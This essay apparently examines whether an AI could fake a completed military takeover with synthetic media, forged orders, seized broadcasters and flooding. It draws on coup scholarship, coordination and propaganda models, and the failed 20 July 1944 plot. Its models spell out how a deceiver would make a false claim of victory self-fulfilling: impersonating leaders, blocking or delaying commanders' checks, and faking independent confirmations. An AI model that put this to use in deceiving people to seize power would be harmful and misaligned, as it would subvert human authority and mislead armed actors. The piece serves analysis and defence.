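# Manufacturing a Fait Accompli: Could an AI Fake a Completed Takeover with Synthetic Media and Seized Communications?

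## Why takeovers depend on what armed actors believe

A coup d'état is an attempt by part of a state's own armed forces to overthrow its government. Most of the people who decide its outcome are armed actors outside the plot. These commanders, units and police learn of the attempt while it is under way and must choose, often within hours, whether to help it, resist it or stay in barracks. Plotters have long tried to sway that choice by presenting the takeover as a fait accompli, a change already complete, so that resisting it looks pointless.

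A takeover that is nowhere near complete may still succeed if armed actors believe it has already happened. Suppose a brigade commander turns on the television at dawn and sees a fake broadcast of the head of state announcing a transfer of power to a new council. Then a caller posing as headquarters tells her that the other brigades have accepted the change. Meanwhile, the other commanders are hearing the same story about her. If each of them acts on it, the new council may be governing the country by noon.

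This is a manufactured fait accompli, a false claim that a takeover has succeeded, made to get people to act as if it had. Synthetic media has made part of the scene easier to stage. It consists of audio, images, video or text that AI generates or alters to pass as a record of real people or events. Whether an AI could stage the whole scene, and keep people believing the claim long enough for it to come true, depends on why officers go along with coups.

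### Battles, elections and coordination games

Scholars have mostly pictured coups as either battles or elections. In the battle model, which they associate with Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), the revised edition of a 1968 handbook, the more competent side wins, and secrecy, speed and tactical skill matter most. In the election model, undecided officers behave like voters, and the side that convinces more of them that it is right wins.

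In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh found that neither the battle model nor the election model explains coups well. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, by the historian Danny Orbach (2017), summarises the case against the battle model: both sides belong to the same nation and want to govern it rather than destroy it, so they hold back from heavy force, and the losers usually surrender or flee. Singh's evidence against the election model came from his interviews with officers who had lived through Ghana's many coups. Most of them told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to end up on the winning side, and they felt responsible for their soldiers.

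Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes his definition of such games as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". His formal version, according to Beth Rabinowitz in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, uses a standard puzzle called the battle of the sexes, in which two players want different outcomes but would each rather agree on the less attractive one than split. In a made-up example, officer A favours the government and officer B favours the rebels. If both back the government, A gets 2 and B gets 1. If both back the rebels, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If they back different sides and their men fight, both get 0. Once A expects B to back the rebels, A does better by backing them too (1 against 0), despite preferring the government. Likewise, B does better by backing the government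 if B expects A to do so. The payoffs alone allow two stable outcomes, and the officers' expectations about each other determine which one occurs.

A plot can therefore succeed without popular support or fail despite having it, and the side with more guns can lose. Singh's example of a stronger side losing is the Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters included nearly all the senior figures of the government, and they had Boris Yeltsin surrounded in the Russian parliament. In Orbach's summary, Yeltsin's camp spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the assault at the last moment, and the coup collapsed. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the defenders' bluff, because the plotters were also bickering and distrusted one another,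 as the review essay *Power Lies Trembling* notes.

The same essay retells how Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed troops. The government had gone on air to warn about him and plead with people not to cooperate with him. Soldiers who heard this didn't know how many others were with Rawlings, and the pleading suggested that the government was afraid. Standing aside was the easy choice, and it became easier as more soldiers did it.

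### Rank and success

Singh also built a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238, just over half, succeeded. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes the book's definition of an attempt as an explicit action by some part of the military, police or security forces with intent to overthrow the government. An attempt counts as a success if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different. A false report that emptied the presidential palace for only an afternoon would therefore count as a failure.

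Singh sorted the plotters by rank. Coups from the top are usually led by generals. Coups from the middle are led by majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, and coups from the bottom by enlisted men, non-commissioned officers and officers up to captain. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 197 attempts from the middle and bottom combined. The chance of success rises with the rank of the ringleaders. Singh's explanation is that generals have the connections and standing to control what other officers hear, so they can make the coup look like a fait accompli.

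Albrecht and colleagues found a similarly wide gap in their own data on 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Coups by elite officers succeeded 76.4 percent of the time, and coups by combat officers 29 percent. They define elite officers by political position rather than rank, as insiders such as a defence minister, a chief of staff or a member of a junta. Of the coups they assigned to outsiders, 49 had a general among the plotters.

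Sutton (2016), in a review of Singh's book also titled *Seizing Power*, doubts that the gap between generals and colonels shows that belief decides coups, because higher rank may simply bring more hard power. The objection has some merit, but by Singh's own description colonels run the fighting units, and they still do worse than generals. A general controls his tanks only as long as the colonels think everyone else is still obeying him.

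The warning in Capozza (2026), *When Coups Win*, seems more serious. Plotters act once their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the observed success rate reflects how much risk they will accept. If sergeants with little to lose attempt coups at worse odds than generals do, they would succeed less often even if generals were no more believable. The correlation between rank and success is therefore consistent with Singh's theory but also with this explanation, so the case for the theory depends more on the interviews and case studies.

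### What a broadcast does that a message cannot

If expectations settle the outcome, it matters how a large number of officers come to share the same ones. Suppose five friends lose one another in a big railway station and their phones are dead. Each walks to the large clock because each expects the others to think of it. The clock is a focal point, an outcome on which people converge because each expects the rest to. In a coup, the focal point is a leader. If a loudspeaker announcement then directs the friends to platform 4, all five hear it, know that the others heard it, know that the others know this, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge, and it shifts the focal point from the clock to the platform.

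Suppose instead that a prankster gets hold of the microphone and announces that the clock hall is closed and the rest of the party is already at platform 4. The friends now share what is often called false common knowledge, though strictly it is a common belief, because nobody can know something false. They go to platform 4 just as they would if the announcement were true. Whispering the same message to each friend separately would have worked much less well, because each would have wondered whether the others had heard it and would still have been inclined to go to the clock.

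Singh thinks coup plotters who control a radio or television station should use it to claim that they have already won and that the important units are with them, which he calls "making a fact". Explaining their grievances on air wastes the opportunity, in his view. The broadcast matters because everyone in the military hears it at once. In an interview with *Foreign Policy*, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups*, he says that plotters must convince each officer of their success and that all the other officers expect it.

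*Power Lies Trembling* argues that a claim of victory can work without persuading anyone. An officer who sees through it may still fall in line if she thinks that her colleagues believe it, or that they think she does. Even if every commander privately recognized a synthetic president as fake, each would also need to know that the others had recognized it. Warning each commander privately would not give them that knowledge, but the supposedly defeated leader might do so by publicly broadcasting proof that the claim is false.

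For a small group, a meeting can serve the same purpose as a broadcast. In 1978 essentially all of Ghana's senior commanders wanted to remove the head of state, General Acheampong, but they could not establish this among themselves because a gathering without him would have looked suspicious. Acheampong then sent one general a letter criticising the command structure. The general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup in Acheampong's office. Access to such meetings may be a good part of the advantage that generals have over captains, but it does not help someone who forges videos.

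Singh doubts that social media can replace the radio station. His test case was Venezuela in 2019, when the opposition leader Juan Guaidó used Twitter at about five in the morning to call on the military to rise against Nicolás Maduro. In an interview for GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, Singh said that a viral tweet reaches perhaps 2 percent of the population, over five days. Coups happen in hours. A commander who did see the message could not tell how many colleagues had also seen it, and would have guessed very few, because an officer who followed Guaidó's account risked trouble with military intelligence.

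The danger of following a dissident is specific to Guaidó's position. The lack of simultaneity is a more general objection to social media, though Singh said only that no social media provided it "right now". Any channel, not only radio, would work if officers took for granted that the whole army was paying attention to it at the same moment.

### The claim that can come true

Announcements of victory usually mix factual claims, such as "the president is dead", with behavioural claims about what other people are doing, such as "the army has joined us". Only a behavioural claim can become true because people believe it, and only if enough of the right people believe it in time. In the railway station example, the clock hall stays open even if the five friends believe it is closed. The prankster's claim that the party is at platform 4 is false at first, but it is true ten minutes later because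 the friends believed it and went there. Similarly, a living president stays alive even if his colonels believe he is dead, but an army may change sides if its members believe it already has.

In a remark to the *New York Times* that Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute reproduces, Singh advised hypothetical plotters to say "We've already won" rather than that they can win with their listeners' support.

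Plotters make the factual claim mostly because it makes the behavioural one believable. Armies do not usually abandon a president in a night without a reason, and his death or resignation supplies one. But a single appearance by the president destroys the claim, so plotters have traditionally seized him. Healy (2016) writes in *Facetiming the Coup*, "A captive leader cannot give an interview." *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard*, which uses data on coups from 1950 to 2017, found a positive and significant relationship between capturing the leader and success. Some of this surely reflects strong plots being better at reaching the leader. Still, a forger who has only synthetic media holds no captive, and has to make a factual claim that a free president can contradict.

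The behavioural claim is harder to refute with one appearance because it concerns many units in many places. But every commander who hears that the whole army has changed sides knows that her own unit has not. She can conclude that the announcement is false or that she is the last to hear, probably depending on whether she can reach a colleague she trusts before she has to act.

Anyone who wants to plant such claims has four broad means of deception, which serve different purposes. Impersonation supplies a false speaker whose face or voice armed actors would obey or at least heed. Forged orders put a false instruction into a chain of command. Because soldiers routinely carry out orders, a forged one can set a unit moving even if its commander has no opinion about who is winning, but she doesn't learn from it what other units have received. Channel seizure means taking control of a real broadcaster,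 network or command line, by force or by hacking. By seizing a national broadcaster, the plotters gain an audience whose members know that others are watching or listening too.

Flooding is the release of so many messages that true ones are hard to find or trust. It delays the correction of a false claim but doesn't plant any particular belief. Plotters used to get the same delay by shutting down communications. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that plotters must shut down the stations they are not using, and Good Authority's *Tweeting Turkey* explains that limits on information in the first hours give a small group time to project strength before cautious people make up their minds. Flooding works less well than a shutdown because people who know where to look can still find the true message.

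Synthetic media can help with impersonation, forged orders and flooding, but they do not by themselves supply the shared channel. Even a flawless fake has the same defect as Guaidó's tweet if it arrives on one phone at a time.

### Has the broadcast lost its power?

Luttwak's handbook once took for granted that plotters would target the radio station, but he wrote in his 2016 preface that they can no longer expect to gain much by seizing it. Even very small countries may now have a dozen broadcasters. More important, in his view, people increasingly get their news through social media, which show different things to different audiences, so even a plotter who held every station would gain less than before. During the failed coup in Turkey a few months later, rebels held a major television station, but the president reached the nation through a phone. Many saw this as confirmation of Luttwak's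 view, and Orbach calls Singh's emphasis on the single broadcast "a little dated".

This counts against Singh's advice, but not obviously against his theory. The theory predicts that a false common belief is harder to create if officers no longer share a channel. The government would then also lose a way to reach them all with a prompt denial. *Power Lies Trembling* predicts that radio will stay important for coups in developing countries, because a small, fixed number of channels helps create common knowledge even when few people get their news from radio.

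In his preface, Luttwak also notes that rulers who fear coups keep several separate armed forces and discourage or forbid contact between them. Even a birthday party attended by officers of the army, the national guard and the gendarmerie can lead to interrogations. Luttwak's point is that this makes it hard to plot, but it presumably also makes it hard for a commander who hears that the other forces have changed sides to check whether they have.

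Orbach mainly objects to Singh's evidence. The dataset starts in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, warlord China and imperial Japan, and seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Anderson similarly argues that a country where serial, bloodless coups are normal needs a different analysis from one where a coup is an utter break with legitimacy. Ghanaian officers had seen coups succeed and knew what it was like to serve the next government. An officer in a country that has never had a coup might find the same announcement of a takeover much harder to believe, and we can't tell from Singh's cases how much harder.

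Orbach also thinks that Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers murdered political and military leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. For some hours the coup went as coordination theory predicts. The army's leadership was divided, and undecided officers had begun to think that the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the uprising and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Both sides regarded his word as divine, and from that moment nobody whose support mattered could back the rebels. Treating the emperor as an unusually strong focal point would fit him into Singh's theory, but it would also concede most of Orbach's argument, since no announcement by the rebels could have shifted that focal point. Rabinowitz raises a similar doubt, suggesting that the ability to get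 a convincing message out may depend on whether the military already regards the regime as illegitimate.

A figure like the emperor, whose word overrides everyone's guesses about everyone else, can end a forger's bluff with one sentence if he is free and people can hear him. The same authority makes him the person most worth impersonating.

Orbach still accepts the core of the theory. Each side in a coup has to show as early as possible that the struggle is already over, and neither can now expect to silence the other. He expects the winners of future coups to be those who have lined up media allies beforehand and can make the other side's news seem fake.

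## When a false report of victory can make itself true

If officers mostly want to be on the winning side, as Singh found, a false report of victory works by changing a commander's estimate of who will win. A small model helps work out how much that estimate has to change and what might prevent it from changing. The model's numbers are purely illustrative.

### The joining threshold

A commander thinks that a takeover will hold with probability p, and she can either join it or stand by. If she joins and it holds, she gains a, perhaps a promotion. If she joins and it fails, she loses L, which may mean prison or execution. If she stands by and it holds, she loses c, because the new rulers will distrust her. If she stands by and it fails, nothing changes for her. On average, joining is worth pa − (1 − p)L and standing by is worth −pc, so she prefers to join when

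p > L / (a + c + L).

With a = 1, c = 3 and L = 8, the threshold is 8/12, or 2/3. The formula leaves out her opinion of the government but includes the effect of threats. If the plotters convince her that they will shoot latecomers, and c rises from 3 to 15, the threshold falls to 1/3.

In a real coup, p depends on what the other commanders do. Suppose there are eleven commanders. The takeover holds with probability 0.05 if none of a commander's ten colleagues joins, and each colleague who joins adds 0.09. A commander who expects six colleagues to join puts p at 0.59 and does not join, but one who expects seven puts it at 0.68 and joins.

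This group has two stable outcomes. If the commanders expect nobody to join, they all stand by and the takeover almost certainly fails. If they expect everyone else to join, all eleven do, and the takeover succeeds with probability 0.95. In both cases, their expectations prove correct. A split with five on the plotters' side would not last, because each of the five would see only four others joining and would want to switch back to standing by.

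Suppose a forged broadcast announces that seven brigades have joined when none has. If all eleven commanders believe it, all eleven join, which is more than the broadcast claimed. Eight believers would also be enough, because the other three would then see eight brigades on the move and follow them, but five would be too few. The deceiver therefore doesn't have to fool every commander, but fooling slightly too few is about as bad as fooling none.

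### The value of checking

A commander usually has a third choice. She can find out whether the takeover is holding, which lowers her payoff by w, and then choose correctly.

| Choice | Takeover holds | Takeover fails |
|---|---|---|
| Join at once | 1 | −8 |
| Stand by | −3 | 0 |
| Check, then choose | 1 − w | −w |

Checking first saves her the loss L if the takeover would have failed, so it is better than joining at once when w < (1 − p)L. At p = 0.7 she would join if she had to decide immediately, but checking first is better as long as w is below 2.4, which is more than twice what she could gain by joining.

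Checking is worth most, about 2.7, to a commander who is exactly at the threshold. It is worth 0.4 at p = 0.95 and only 0.08 at p = 0.99. So a commander who is barely convinced has a strong reason to telephone and check. The deceiver must either make her much surer, which takes better evidence, or make checking slow, difficult or impossible. Even if the telephones work, a deadline can prevent checking, for example if she has to declare a side within ten minutes and a check takes an hour.

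The model makes checking look more useful than it is, because it assumes that the takeover has already succeeded or failed when a commander checks. In fact, the outcome depends on what the commanders do next. If she reaches her colleagues five minutes after the false broadcast, she learns that nobody has changed sides, but if she gets through two hours later, after eight of them have acted on it, she correctly learns that most of the army has. The deceiver only needs to delay checks until enough commanders have changed sides, which is much easier than hiding the truth for good. This applies only to claims about people's behaviour, not to other factual claims, such as that the president is dead.

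### Discounting and independent reports

How confident the commander should be in a report depends on how often false reports appear. Suppose the chance of a real takeover on a given morning is 0.001, and a real takeover produces a report with probability 0.9. Over a million mornings, there would be 1,000 takeovers and 900 true reports. If a morning without a takeover produces a false report with probability 0.0001, there would also be about 100 false reports, so the commander should be about 90 percent sure that a report is true. If that probability is 0.01, there would be nearly 10,000 false reports and the same 900 true ones, so she should be only about 8 percent sure. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief from evidence.

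A single report would bring her to the threshold of 2/3 only if false ones appeared on fewer than about one morning in 2,200. Synthetic media that is easy to make could therefore become less effective, since officers who see fakes every month will stop reacting to them and to true reports. She should discount a report less in a crisis, so a forger would do best to wait for one. If soldiers are already in the streets and the chance of a real takeover that morning is 0.1, the same report, with the same 0.01 rate of fakes, should make her about 91 percent sure.

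A second report from an independent source would take her from 8 percent to about 89 percent. If it came from the same deceiver, it should leave her at 8 percent, because anyone who has faked one report can fake a second. The second report helps the deceiver only if she wrongly thinks it is independent.

Colleagues who watched the same broadcast are not independent sources either. *Regime Change in Large Information Networks* (Milán and de Martí, 2018) models people who truthfully share what they know with their neighbours before deciding whether to attack a regime. Sharing pools their information but also makes neighbours' beliefs more alike.

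Conversation can even make a doubtful report more powerful. *The Power of Whispers*, by Chen, Lu and Suen, models a rumour that everyone hears and that may be either informative or pure noise. Each person compares it with her private impression of the regime's strength, then tells one other person whether she believes it. If the rumour is far from the truth, most people hear disbelief from their partners, and the rumour dies out. If it is close to the truth, many people hear it confirmed and react strongly. A regime can then fall to a doubtful rumour when it would have survived the same news from a source that everyone trusted. This suggests that a deceiver would do better to claim that a few disaffected brigades have mutinied than that the whole army has. But the model assumes that people talk to their peers honestly, and a deceiver who could imitate those peers might make an extreme rumour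 work too.

Even a commander who correctly judges that the report is 92 percent likely to be fake should join if she expects seven of her colleagues to believe it.

Tyson and Smith found something similar in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, which models two groups. Opponents of a regime choose whether to rebel, while its adherents choose whether to support or desert it. Even if the adherents know much more than the opponents, both groups respond identically to public information, because well-informed people have to anticipate what badly informed people will do. By this logic, a palace guard who knows the president is alive might still desert if the rest of the country thinks he is dead.

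### Private calls and the electronic mail game

If a forger telephones commanders one at a time, they do not hear the report together. A puzzle that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989 shows how much this can matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through it with two people whose computers exchange e-mails automatically. The example below is a military version.

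Two commanders, North and South, would gain by joining a takeover together, but only if the palace guard has defected. A commander who joins alone is ruined, a loss far greater than the gain from success. The guard has defected with probability 0.49, and only North can see whether it has. If it has, her computer e-mails South's, South's computer sends a confirmation, North's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost.

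If South hears nothing, the guard has almost certainly not defected, so South stands by. Suppose the guard has defected but North gets no confirmation. Either North's message was lost (probability 0.01), or it arrived and South's reply was lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, so North must think it more likely than not that South heard nothing and will stand by. North therefore stands by too, even though she knows the guard has defected.

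South is no better off after one message. If she hears nothing more, her confirmation most likely got lost, in which case North never received it and is standing by. So South stands by as well. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. Neither commander moves, even if both know that the guard has defected, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers.

Most real officers would probably act after two or three confirmations, since the paradox requires each commander to be certain that the other reasons with perfect consistency at every step. Still, private messages leave each commander with a doubt about the other that more private messages may not remove. *Faulty Communication*, which extends the game to more than two players, found that the problem persists even if the players meet publicly, as long as they never all meet at once.

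A forger's separate calls all come from one centre instead of passing back and forth, so the forger need not have the same problem. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) studies a version of the email game in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. The players can then coordinate on the risky joint action if messages fail rarely enough. In the eleven-commander example, a commander would join if she thought each colleague had a better than 69 percent chance of getting the call and acting on it.

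The forger's difficulty is that a commander who gets the call has only the caller's word that anyone else got one, and she can check by ringing a colleague. If the colleague has heard nothing, she has reason to doubt the story. But if the colleague got the same call, he will sincerely seem to confirm it, and the commander will mistake two reports from the same deceiver for independent evidence.

### Edmond's model of propaganda

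So far the commander has known how often reports are false. In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2011), the economist Chris Edmond models the harder case in which people know that someone is distorting their information but not by how much. Each regime has a strength, θ, and falls if the share of citizens who rise against it exceeds θ. A citizen rises if she thinks the chance of success is above a threshold of the same form as the commander's. A regime with θ below 0 falls whatever people do, and one with θ of 1 or more always survives. Regimes in between are fragile. When everyone knows a fragile regime's exact strength, it falls if they all expect it to fall and survives if they all expect it to survive.

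Only one of these two outcomes remains if each citizen observes θ privately and with a small error. Economists call this a global game. Nobody can be sure what the others have seen, so expectations about them are no longer arbitrary, and a regime falls only if its strength is below 1 minus the joining threshold. With a threshold of 2/3, regimes weaker than 1/3 fall and the rest survive. Edmond notes that a sufficiently precise public signal often brings back more than one outcome. This may be the neatest formal account of how a national broadcast could help a plotter, because the outcome can then depend again on what citizens expect each other to do.

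Edmond then lets the regime spend resources to make itself look stronger than it is. The citizens are rational and know it may be doing this, so they discount what they see, but typically not enough, as Edmond (2007) put it in an earlier draft, *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes*. Regimes of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts, so a citizen doesn't know how much to subtract. If every regime exaggerated by the same amount, citizens would subtract that amount and the propaganda would have no effect.

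The citizens also have to decide separately. A single decision-maker with extremely precise information would work out the regime's true strength and topple every fragile regime, but separate citizens with equally precise information topple none of them, because each has to guess what the others are guessing.

He therefore distinguishes the quantity of information from its reliability. Quantity is the total precision of what citizens receive, which grows with the number of media outlets. Reliability is the weight that outlets put on reporting the truth rather than accommodating the regime, and it raises the cost of manipulation. Once quantity is high enough, more of it helps the regime, because citizens' impressions cluster tightly around the inflated average and a small push changes many decisions at once. More reliability hurts the regime under the same conditions. When the cost of manipulation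 is proportional to its amount, a given percentage change in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same percentage change in quantity, so a 5 percent rise in reliability roughly cancels a 10 percent rise in quantity.

Radio in Nazi Germany is one of his examples of information becoming more plentiful but less reliable. The regime subsidised cheap sets, and by 1939 about 70 percent of households owned one. The internet may increase both the quantity and the reliability of information, which on his figures would weaken regimes overall.

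In the published article of the same title, Edmond (2013) distinguishes the precision of signals from their number. More precise signals can make a regime harder to overthrow. But increasing the number of signals makes overthrow easier, because the regime has more to manipulate, unless there are strong economies of scale in controlling information. Synthetic media might provide such economies, since the hundredth copy of a deepfake of a president costs almost nothing, though getting a hundred trusted outlets to carry it would still be expensive.

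*Creating Confusion* applies a related model to social media, which it assumes gives people more precise information but also makes manipulation easier. If manipulation becomes easy enough, the manipulator gains and the public ends up worse informed. Manipulation in this model makes people's beliefs noisier without biasing them, so the model describes flooding better than a false claim of victory.

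Honest outlets offer only limited protection. In Edmond's numerical examples, which he calls only suggestive, a regime could still gain from manipulation when citizens' clean information was five times as precise as the tainted kind. The gain was relatively larger when the regime distorted a signal that everyone shared. An organised opposition that slanted information the other way made regimes easier to overthrow, but regimes still benefited from manipulation when signals were precise enough.

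The deceiver here, however, is a sitting government. A fake council that claims to have taken power also wants people to think resistance is hopeless, but in Edmond's model propaganda saves only regimes with some strength of their own. A regime with θ below 0 is doomed and doesn't bother to lie. A council that exists only on video presumably belongs in that class, at least until somebody obeys it. The model therefore suggests that a forged broadcast is more likely to work for a plotter with two battalions than for one with no troops.

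Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2026), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, come closer to the usurper's position by letting both the regime and an opposition leader distort citizens' information. In their model, a regime on the brink of collapse spends nothing on propaganda, but the opposition does. The model also includes partisans who attack the regime regardless of what they hear. With a joining threshold of 2/3, and before either side distorts anything, making a tenth of the population partisans raises the strength a regime needs to survive from about 0.33 to 0.40. Real supporters therefore add to the attack themselves and embolden others to join. Lukyanov and Makhmudova assume that citizens take what they see at face value, and they admit this assumption may overstate the power of propaganda.

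### Fear, loyalty, law and habit

Everyone in these models weighs odds against payoffs. The models can represent loyalty as a penalty d that the commander incurs whenever she joins usurpers, whether or not they win. Her threshold for joining becomes (L + d)/(a + c + L). With d = 2 it rises from 0.67 to 0.83, and with d = 4 it reaches 1, so no report of victory could persuade her to join.

A few such people can protect the rest. If four of the eleven commanders would never join, and everyone knows it, then each of the other seven can expect at most six others to join. At six, p is only 0.59, so the outcome in which all seven join is no longer stable. The deceiver would then have to hide the loyalty of those four as well as the fact that nobody has joined.

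Edmond similarly counts avoiding the shame of having stayed at home as a possible part of the gain from joining a successful uprising. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, add a "warm glow" for citizens who help to restore a good ruler after a coup. But a payoff that a better offer could outweigh is a poor description of some loyalties, such as that of an officer who would die for the president.

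Fear is also hard to represent with a fixed L. A frightened commander may fixate on being executed and do nothing even at p = 0.9, or she may join whichever side has armed men outside her door. An officer may instead want to know whether the new council has the legal right to give her orders, and a report that it has won is irrelevant to that question. A forged resignation, or a forged order from a lawful superior, would be more likely to sway her.

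Boleslavsky and colleagues' closest concept to habit is what they call the inertia of acquiescence. Because people have something to lose by protesting, more information in favour of doing nothing soon makes little difference, while information in favour of action keeps bringing more people out. A deceiver who only needs people to stay at home may therefore not have to convince them of much. The paper's example of a real fait accompli is the removal of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, which the public learned of only after the plotters had sidelined his allies and replaced the palace guards.

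The models also leave out soldiers' habit of obeying orders, which lets a forged order work even on an officer who hasn't estimated p.

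## Berlin, 20 July 1944: real command lines carrying a false report of Hitler's death

On 20 July 1944 a group of German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler with a bomb and take over the state. Hitler survived, but for several hours the officers sent orders across Germany based on the claim that he was dead. The orders came from a real headquarters, over its usual teleprinter lines, under an emergency plan that the recipients already had. The coup collapsed by midnight despite these advantages, which a forger with only synthetic media would lack.

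### The plan and the message

The plot centred on the Reserve Army, which commanded troops stationed inside Germany and had its headquarters in a Berlin complex called the Bendlerblock. General Friedrich Fromm commanded the Reserve Army, and Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg was his chief of staff. General Friedrich Olbricht ran one of the army's main offices.

*Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) traces how Operation Valkyrie became a coup plan. It began as a way to raise reinforcements quickly after the heavy losses of the winter of 1941–42. Olbricht widened it to cover unrest at home, such as a revolt by prisoners of war, and in 1943 Henning von Tresckow and then Stauffenberg adapted it to overthrow the regime. The commanders of Germany's seventeen military districts had held the official version since August 1943. Every Friday they reported to Olbricht's staff how many Valkyrie troops they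 had ready.

The first message to the districts, translated into English in Stauffenberg's *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group* (1944), opened with "The Führer Adolf Hitler is dead". In it the plotters accused a clique of party leaders of exploiting Hitler's death to seize power, declared martial law, and placed the police, the party and the Waffen-SS, the party's own army, under military command. They signed it with the name of Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben. He was in the officers' reserve, but they hoped his reputation would be enough.

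A district commander had good reason to obey. The orders came from the headquarters that normally sent them, and Valkyrie existed for emergencies of this kind. Authentication would not have exposed the problem, because the message came from the Bendlerblock and nobody had altered it on the way. But Hitler was alive, and the plotters issued some orders in the name of Fromm, whom they had locked up after he refused to take part. According to Winfried Heinemann's *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs* (2020), Hitler's headquarters long assumed that Fromm was behind the orders.

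The report of Hitler's death also dealt with the problem of loyalty. German soldiers had sworn a personal oath to him, and Jander argues that his death would have released them from it and brought several undecided generals over. In the model of the joining threshold, his death would have removed the penalty d. A commander who believed the story about the party clique would even have thought he was putting down a coup rather than joining one.

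Stauffenberg flew back to Berlin believing that the bomb had killed Hitler, so the case shows how a false report affects the people who receive it, but not how well a deliberate lie would have worked. Someone who knew that Hitler could still speak would have tried harder to silence him or called off the coup. Stauffenberg had always said that a coup could not succeed while Hitler was alive. The plotters did, however, deliberately invent the clique of party leaders. It is also unclear what Stauffenberg still believed by the evening, when he was telling the districts that Hitler was dead despite repeated radio reports that he was not.

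### Losing the race to inform the army

The main events ran as follows, though accounts differ by half an hour or so on some of the times.

| Time | The plotters | Hitler's side |
|---|---|---|
| 12:42 | Stauffenberg's bomb explodes at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia | Hitler survives with slight injuries |
| 13:15 | Stauffenberg takes off for Berlin | |
| 14:00 | The first preparatory orders go out | |
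| About 16:00 | The Valkyrie operation gets under way | |
| About 16:30 | Stauffenberg reaches his office | Fromm has already learned by telephone that Hitler is alive |
| 17:00 | | Radio starts reporting that Hitler has survived |
| 18:30 | Troops complete a cordon around the government quarter | |
| About 19:00 | | Hitler telephones the cordon's commander |
| 21:05 | Stauffenberg's efforts to convince the districts that Hitler is dead end | |
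| About 22:30 | | Loyal officers start a gunfight in the Bendlerblock |
| Around midnight | | Fromm has Stauffenberg and three others shot |

The plotters first failed at Hitler's headquarters. General Erich Fellgiebel, the armed forces' chief of signals, belonged to the plot and was supposed to cut off its communications. Blaine Taylor, in a popular account, writes that he cut nothing, whereas historians more often describe a partial block. Any block was too brief. By the time Stauffenberg was back in his office, Fromm had spoken by telephone to Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, who was with Hitler.

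The orders also went out late. The plotters had originally meant to alert the troops in the morning, before the bomb went off. Heinemann explains that they did this on 15 July, when Stauffenberg took a bomb to a meeting with Hitler but did not set it off. They barely managed to pass off the alert as an exercise, and Fromm shouted at Olbricht about it. They could not risk another false alarm, so on 20 July they waited until the afternoon. Stauffenberg was in the air for two and a half hours of the delay, because the plot needed him both to plant the bomb in East Prussia and to run the coup in Berlin.

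Most district headquarters then needed time to decode the orders, so many commanders received the message announcing Hitler's death together with the radio report that he was alive. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* adds that opposing commands from Hitler's headquarters arrived at the same time. Most commanders waited to see what would happen. Because the plot needed them to act, their waiting was enough to defeat it.

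Finally, the plotters never controlled the radio. They had planned to, but the signals officers with the necessary expertise did not turn up. The regime broadcast its denial to the whole country at once, so the denial came far closer to common knowledge than the plotters' teleprinter messages did.

The denial was not conclusive. In the Bendlerblock, Olbricht and Stauffenberg told their colleagues that it was a propaganda lie, which was plausible in Nazi Germany. The official communiqué, transcribed in the forum thread *Assassination attempt on Adolf Hitler (7-20-44)*, named the wounded and claimed that Hitler had gone straight back to work and received Benito Mussolini. But Hitler did not speak on the radio until that night, when he blamed a small clique of ambitious officers (Rothfels, 1960, *20. Juli 1944*).

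Even so, the radio reports turned people in the plotters' own building against them. Lieutenant Wolfram Röhrig, who ran its signals centre, began to delay the plotters' messages and eventually stopped sending them. Most of the staff knew nothing of the plot. At about 21:00 a group of them, led by Lieutenant Colonel Franz Herber, asked Olbricht what was going on and got no convincing answer. They armed themselves, overpowered the plotters and freed Fromm.

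Heinemann thinks they feared the regime would punish them for a plan that others had made without telling them. This fits Singh's account of officers who want to end up on the winning side. But Heinemann also mentions ambition, resentment at not having been trusted, and the oath to Hitler as possible motives, and doesn't choose between them.

### Where troops obeyed

In Paris, the army arrested the SS and the Gestapo, the secret police, and kept them out of action for "several hours", according to the German Resistance Memorial Center. This was the coup's greatest success outside Berlin, but it is weak evidence of the false report's power, because plotters there had prepared the arrests in advance. The German commander in the west, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, did not want to continue once he knew the bomb had failed. Taylor quotes him as saying, "Yes, if only the swine were dead!"

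Commanders in Vienna, Prague and Kassel carried out some of the Valkyrie orders until the situation turned against the plotters in the early evening. No exact durations are available, but if the main orders went out at about 16:00 and took time to decode, obedience there can hardly have lasted more than about three hours. Three cities out of seventeen districts were also too few to make the other commanders feel left behind.

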